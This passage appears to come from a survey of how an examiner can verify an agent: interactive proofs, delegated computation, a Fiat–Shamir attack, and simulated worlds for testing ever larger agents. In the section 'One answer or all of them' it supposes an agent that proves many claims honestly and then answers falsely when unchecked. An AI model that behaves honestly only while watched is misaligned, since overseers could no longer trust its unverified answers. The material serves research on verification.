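3. The agent sends a polynomial in y that fits this claim. The examiner picks a random y, say 7, and computes the original expression at x = 5 and y = 7, which is 782. The agent's polynomial almost certainly gives something else.

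Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a false claim nearly always leads to another false claim, until the last one, which the examiner can check directly. All the arithmetic uses remainders modulo a prime larger than any possible count. With a smaller prime, the agent could add the prime to the true count without being caught. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the prime 2^127 − 1 is large enough. The examiner needs 100 rounds, and the chance of accepting a wrong count is less than one in a trillion. Counting by trying every assignment would take 2^100 steps.

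Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method, called the sum-check protocol, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an agent can convince a polynomial-time examiner of every true "yes", and no agent has more than a small chance of convincing the examiner of a false one. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes.

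Many questions about games are in PSPACE, such as whether the first player can force a win on an n-by-n board when the game must end within a polynomial number of moves. If the agent beats the examiner at such a game, the examiner learns only that the agent is the better player. But the agent can use Shamir's protocol to convince the examiner that no opponent has a defence.

The theorem also limits what an agent can prove. Given exponential time, the examiner could settle the same question alone, using only polynomial memory, by working through every possible exchange of messages. Interacting with one agent therefore makes up for the examiner's lack of time, but having more than polynomial memory doesn't let the agent prove anything more.

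Two agents that can't communicate can prove more than one can, because the examiner can check their answers against each other. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in 1990 that two such agents can convince a polynomial-time examiner of the answer to any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that if the two agents share entangled quantum particles, they can convince the examiner that a given program eventually stops, which no program can decide in general.

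### Agents with realistic computing power

In Shamir's protocol, an honest agent may need exponential time to prove a claim. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed a protocol in 2008 for an agent that has run a long but feasible computation. The agent needs only polynomial time to prove the result, and extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest agent.

The method treats the computation as a circuit arranged in layers. The agent begins with a claim about the output. The sum-check protocol reduces this to a claim about the layer below, and repeats the step for each layer until it reaches a claim about the input, which the examiner can check by reading the input once. For a circuit with 1,000 layers of a billion gates each, this takes roughly 60 short rounds per layer, or 60,000 in all, while rerunning the computation would take a trillion gate operations. The wiring must follow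 a simple pattern, since otherwise the examiner would have to spend time reading it.

The saving is smaller for computations that can't be split into many parallel parts, because they have more layers. In 2016 Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found a protocol with a constant number of rounds for long computations that use little memory. The 2008 paper also shows that an examiner with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length can check any polynomial-time computation, if it can reread the input and take polynomial time itself.

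Other methods replace the conversation with a single short proof. Arka Rai Choudhuri, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin constructed such proofs in 2021 for all polynomial-time computations, assuming that learning with errors is hard. But an agent strong enough to break the underlying cryptography could get a false claim accepted, whereas the 2008 protocol is safe against agents of any strength.

The Fiat–Shamir method is a common way to remove the conversation. It replaces the examiner's coin flips with numbers that a public scrambling function computes from the agent's messages. Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed in 2025 that this can fail for a widely used protocol based on the 2008 one. For any scrambling function, they could rewrite a program without changing what it computes, then produce an accepted proof of a false output. The rewritten program computes the scrambling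 function itself, so it can compute the questions in advance. The attack doesn't work against an examiner that flips real coins.

### One answer or all of them

These protocols check one claim at a time. An agent could prove a million claims and then give a false answer to the next question if nobody asked for a proof. The earlier proofs would still be valid, but they wouldn't show what the agent does when it doesn't have to prove anything.

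An examiner who has the agent's code can ask for a proof about all its behaviour, such as a proof that it never answers 0 to a 100-bit input. Each input leads to exactly one correct record of the program's run, so the examiner can write a formula whose satisfying assignments correspond one to one with the inputs that produce a 0. The examiner can then use the sum-check protocol to confirm that the number of such assignments is zero. Testing the agent only from outside would require trying all 2^100 inputs to rule out a single secret input that produces a 0.

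For most programs, a proof that the code never gives a wrong answer is only a theoretical possibility, because constructing it may take about as much work as running the program on every input. The proof also requires an exact definition of a wrong answer, which is available for arithmetic but not for conversation. The examiner also has to know that this code produced the agent's replies, which the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum can establish for one reply at a time. An examiner that has the code can also search directly for failures, as Gutfreund and colleagues do with SAT solvers.

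### Proving that something is complex

An examiner might instead want to establish how complex an agent is. Any program that prints a string gives an upper limit on the string's description length, but lower limits are harder to prove. Gregory Chaitin showed in the early 1970s that for any consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic, there is a number L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has a description length greater than L. L is only slightly larger than the length of the shortest program that lists the system's theorems.

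The proof uses a search like the one in Legg's result about provably good predictors. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits can list all the theorems of a formal system. A longer program can search that list for the first theorem of the form "the description length of x is greater than L" and print x. It needs the original 10,000 bits, about 2 log₂ L bits to store L, and a constant number of bits for the extra instructions. If L is 11,000 and the constant is a few hundred bits, the whole program is shorter than L. If it found such a theorem, it would print x, although the theorem implies that no program that short can do so. The system could also prove that the program prints x, so it would be inconsistent. If the system is consistent, the search therefore never ends.

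So no examiner working in this system can prove that an agent's description length is more than 11,000 bits, even if the agent's code fills a data centre. The code might be the output of a short program that nobody has found, as AlphaZero's code would be if we lost its training program and seed.

If an examiner records a million coin flips, the chance that the resulting string has a description shorter than 999,000 bits is less than one in 2^1,000. The examiner can therefore be nearly certain that the string is complex, even though the formal system can't prove it. One could add that statement as an axiom, but the axiom would have to contain the string, so the enlarged system would itself take about a million bits to describe.

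## How large must a simulated world be to keep testing larger agents?

With enough computing time, an agent can predict a simulated world perfectly once it can store the world's rules and current state. To keep testing such agents, a world needs more memory than the largest of them. If agents have limited computing time, a much smaller world can be enough, as long as more powerful agents can predict the consequences of its rules better than weaker agents can.

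### Why fixed tests run out

In psychometrics, the science of mental testing, a response curve shows how the chance of answering a question correctly rises with ability. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, adapts these curves to artificial agents. A standard formula for them is

p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the question's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing correctly, and a sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a question has four options, so c = 0.25, and let a = 1 and b = 0. An agent with ability 0 is right 62.5% of the time, one with ability 5 is right 99.5% of the time, and one with ability 10 is right 99.997% of the time. On a test of 100 such questions, the two stronger agents will usually both score 99 or 100. The strongest makes one mistake in about 29,000 questions on average.

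Some tests change over time to stay difficult. Permuted MNIST uses a standard collection of handwritten digits, stored as images of 784 pixels. From time to time it rearranges the pixels of every image in the same new way, and the agent has to learn to recognise the digits again. But an agent that already knows the digits only has to work out the rearrangement, which takes about 6,400 bits to specify. Once it can do this easily, extra memory helps little.

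Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, argue that increasing an agent's size brings sharply diminishing returns in tests of this kind. They also object that the changes are abrupt and artificial. Each new rearrangement is unrelated to the earlier ones, so even an agent with unlimited memory would have to keep learning. Under the big world hypothesis, by contrast, an agent has to keep learning because it is too small to hold everything useful about its world.

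### Two requirements for a better test

Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that predicts a stream of observations. After each observation X_t, it updates its internal state U_t. Its capacity c is a limit on I(H_t; U_t), the information its state holds about its observation history H_t. Capacity therefore limits a kind of working memory, but not the length of the agent's program or its computing time.

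The agent's error is the average gap between its predictions and the best predictions that anyone could make from the full history, measured by the logarithms of their probabilities. Let L(c) be the lowest long-run error that any agent of capacity c can achieve. The first requirement is that, for some k above 0,

L(c) = Θ(1/c^k),

which means that L(c) always stays between two fixed multiples of 1/c^k. Kumar and colleagues call such an environment k-complex. If k = 1, cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times the capacity, however large the agent already is. With k = ½ it takes a hundred times the capacity, and with k = 2 about 3.2 times. If each added bit halved the error instead, going from 1,000 bits to 1,010 would cut it by a factor of 1,024, and all agents much above that size would be practically perfect.

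The second requirement is that the best agent of any fixed capacity never stops learning:

lim sup I(X_{t+1}; U_{t+1} | U_t) > 0.

In other words, the agent's state must keep taking in information from new observations that it did not already hold.

A world that endlessly repeats the same 1,000 random bits fails both requirements. An agent with c bits of capacity can store c of them, so its error is 1 − c/1,000 bits per round. The error reaches zero at c = 1,000 and stays there for any larger agent. An agent with 500 bits can store every other bit during the first cycle and never change what it stored, and no agent of that size does better.

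Kumar and colleagues also prove that an agent's error is the sum of two parts, "forgetting" and "implasticity". Forgetting is the loss of stored information that would have helped with later predictions, so discarding information that has no bearing on the future adds no error. Implasticity is the failure to store useful information when it arrives. The agent that stores every other bit has an error of half a bit per round, all from implasticity. Another agent with 500 bits might always remember the latest 500 observations. It would discard each bit 500 rounds before that bit came up again, so its error would be a full bit per round, all from forgetting.

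### Predicting half of a small world

Kumar and colleagues propose Rule 110 as an example of a suitable world. It is a cellular automaton in which every cell in a row is 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless it and both neighbours are 1; otherwise it becomes 0. Matthew Cook proved in 2004 that an infinite row following this rule can run any program.

The test uses a row of 32 cells with its ends joined. The agent sees 16 of them and has to predict those 16 up to 16 steps ahead. Since influence spreads by at most one cell per step, the hidden half can affect only the two outermost visible cells after one step, but all 16 after eight steps. The world starts from the number 1 in binary, runs for 100 steps, restarts from the number 2, and so on. The restarts keep the row from settling into a loop.

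The agents were neural networks of different sizes. Deeper networks made fewer errors when predicting 16 steps ahead, and the improvement roughly followed a power law. For longer predictions, doubling a network's size about halved its error, as expected if k were 1. Some networks gradually lost their ability to learn, and repeatedly pulling their weights back towards the starting values during training helped prevent this.

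However, this world can't meet the first requirement for agents of every size. A row of w cells has at most 2^w states. If its starting state is random, the entire history holds at most w bits of information, because everything after the start follows from the rule. An agent with w bits of capacity (four bytes for 32 cells) and enough computing time can predict as well as the full history allows, so L(c) is zero from c = w onwards.

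The actual test is easier still for an agent that knows how the test works, because the starting rows come in a fixed order. A short program could generate every observation without storing anything about the past, so under the formal definition even an agent with zero capacity could predict without error. The networks made errors because they had to learn the rule's effects and predict many steps ahead from half the row. The experiment is therefore evidence that a larger network helps with this computation, but it doesn't measure L(c).

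Kumar and colleagues argue that an infinite row would meet both requirements, although they don't prove that the error would follow a power law. Simulating an infinite row takes more memory as the simulation runs. After t steps, the 16 visible cells can depend on t of the original cells on either side, so a million steps can require about two million cells.

### Structure that a limited observer can learn

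An agent with limited computing time may be unable to predict even a small world, as with the pseudorandom function that has a 128-bit key. But such a world makes a poor test, because all agents that can't find the key are right about half the time, even if one is a million times larger than another. A useful test needs patterns that an agent can learn gradually.

Finzi and colleagues define a measure of such patterns, which they call epiplexity. Let X be random data, and consider all programs P that run within a time limit T and assign a probability P(x) to each possible value x of the data. Choose the program that minimises

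|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, and the second term is the "time-bounded entropy", the part that remains unpredictable.

Coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to every string. A repeating pattern has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, n bits of output from a pseudorandom generator also have nearly n bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity.

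One experiment compared three cellular automata by training language models to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. Under Rule 15, which is periodic, the models soon reached the best possible predictions. Under Rule 30 they made no progress, because the output looked random to them. Under Rule 54 they kept improving slowly as they used more computation, and its data had by far the highest epiplexity. The three rules are equally short, so the length of a world's rules is a poor guide to how much an agent can learn from that world.

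You can roughly estimate epiplexity by adding up how far a model's prediction loss is above its final value during training. If the loss falls steadily from 1 bit per symbol to 0.4 over a million symbols, the estimate is ½ × 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 300,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues also use a slower, more rigorous method, which usually gives smaller figures. Their general proof guarantees only that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some n-bit data grows at least in proportion to log n, which is on the order of 40 bits for a trillion bits of data.

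More computing power can also make a world less informative. In another experiment with Rule 54, models had to predict 64 steps ahead. Some predicted the final row directly, while others worked through 16 stages of four steps each. When computing power was low, the direct method did better, and the models' epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Finzi and colleagues think these models were learning shortcuts, such as what happens when gliders like those in the Game of Life collide. Above a certain level of computing power, the staged method suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the models could now apply the simple rule step by step.

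A test based on Rule 54 would therefore stop rewarding larger agents at about that point. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon with natural data, because simulating the underlying physics would take far too much computation. Publishing a simulator's code could have a similar effect. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that a simulated market crisis can teach a risk model a great deal, but the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse if the learner also receives the code.

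### Playing against a copy

In board games, short rules can lead to long strategies. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, while Finzi and colleagues put AlphaZero's network at tens of millions of parameters. A short program could play perfectly by searching every line of play, but its running time would grow exponentially with the size of the board. An examiner can therefore make the game much harder by enlarging the board, which barely lengthens the rules.

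In self-play, the agent's opponent is a copy of itself, so the opponent improves whenever the agent does. Such a world has a short description if it receives the agent as an input, as an extended environment does, but it needs enough working memory to run the copy.

Self-play is more useful for practice than for measuring progress, because two identical players who take turns going first each earn half the points on average, whether they are beginners or champions. To measure progress, the examiner has to match the agent against earlier versions or other players. A copy may also share the agent's weaknesses and never exploit them. And if the game is simple, self-play can stop testing the agent altogether. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 legal positions, so an agent can memorise a good move for each one and then draw every game against its copy.

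### A test that adapts to the agent

An examiner can also generate new worlds during the test. Legg and Hutter suggested scoring an agent in a large sample of simulated environments, weighted by their complexity. They proposed measuring complexity with something like Leonid Levin's Kt instead of description length, which no program can compute. Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length.

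Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object that weighting environments by 2^(−K) would give about 95% of the total weight to roughly 16 very simple ones. A complex environment may also be easy. If only one sequence of 20 actions leads to the complicated part of a world, an agent acting at random has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, so nearly every such agent will experience the world as simple.

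The proposed "anytime" test adjusts its difficulty to suit the agent and can stop at any moment, though more testing time makes the score more accurate. Each environment must respond quickly, and the agent's choices must always be able to change its later rewards, which rules out traps like HeavenHell. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average zero.

In one of their examples, the agent sees three cells and has a button for each. One cell holds a white ball, another a black ball, and the third is empty. Pressing a cell's button gives a reward of 1 for the white ball, −1 for the black ball and 0 for the empty cell. Each round shows one of four arrangements at random: empty–white–black, empty–black–white, white–empty–black or white–black–empty.

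| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Press the white ball's button | 1 |
| Always press button 1 | ½ |
| Press a random button | 0 |
| Always press button 2 | −¼ |
| Always press button 3 | −¼ |

Button 1 does well because its cell holds the white ball in two of the four arrangements and never holds the black one. A positive score therefore doesn't prove that an agent has learned to look for the white ball.

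*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes an early trial of a universal intelligence test on AI algorithms and humans. According to *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. Possible reasons include that it didn't adapt to the agent, used only simple patterns, and contained no noise or social behaviour.

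### Measuring difficulty by what succeeds

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, defines a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest policy that does well enough:

h(μ) = min { L(π) : E[R(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε }.

Here L(π) is the length of policy π in bits, R is its score on task μ, from 0 to 1, and ε is the examiner's tolerance. If we rescale the ball game's rewards to this range, always pressing button 1 scores 0.75 and pressing the white ball's button scores 1. The one-button policy is good enough when ε = 0.3 but not when ε = 0.1. In the second case, the difficulty is the length of a policy that looks for the white ball.

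Under this definition, an agent whose program has L bits must fail every task with a difficulty above L, because if it succeeded, the task's difficulty would be at most L. So no agent can pass every task in a series that keeps getting more difficult. But Hernández-Orallo notes that an environment's complexity is roughly an upper limit on its difficulty, since a policy can contain the environment's program. By this measure, testing larger agents requires environments with longer descriptions.

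Chess shows why computing time matters as well. A perfect player might need only about 5,000 bits for the rules and a search program, but no computer could finish the search. Hernández-Orallo therefore considers adding the logarithm of the number of steps to the policy's length. But examining each of the roughly 5 × 10^44 legal chess positions once would add only about 150 bits. The added term also removes the guarantee that every agent eventually fails, because a short program can succeed at a very difficult task by running for a very long time. Limiting the number of steps restores the guarantee.

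This measure of difficulty doesn't always help compare agents. Opening a silent lock with a random 100-bit code requires a policy of about 100 bits, but an agent that doesn't have the code can only guess, however capable it is. The measure also depends on the programming language and can take a lot of computation. The C-test, a set of letter puzzles that Hernández-Orallo helped develop in the 1990s, rates each puzzle by Kt. Critics he quotes say that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the test meant running over two trillion programs. He replies that test designers can do this work in advance, and that it is better than giving agents thousands of useless tasks.

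*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find a good policy and check that it works. A task may give hints that shorten the search, and a general policy such as "learn from the examples" may be easier to find than a specialised one. The examiner has to draw questions at random from a large set, since an agent can pass a small fixed set with a lookup table.

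### Worlds that can grow

Some recent simulators make it easier to vary size and difficulty. *ForagerSim* (2026) generates worlds in which an agent must explore, build a map and find its way. Each simulated step takes no more computation in a larger world, and an examiner can change the layout, scale, observations and dynamics separately. Separate control helps because a larger maze isn't necessarily a harder test of memory. In an earlier set of mazes, agents with no memory succeeded just by following the walls.

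A language model can also act as the simulated world. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses one to train agents, adding problems that rarely occur in real environments. This raised the agents' scores by 12.3 points on one test and 16.3 on another. The simulation becomes less accurate if the model doesn't receive a detailed description of the starting state.

Errors in a simulated world can also reward the wrong behaviour, because an agent trained there may learn to exploit them. *GlobeBench* (2026) measures how accurately language models simulate environments such as code, workplace software and games. It has 1,632 items, with correct responses taken from actual execution, and no model solves even half of them. One skill it tests is remembering a value the agent stored many turns earlier.
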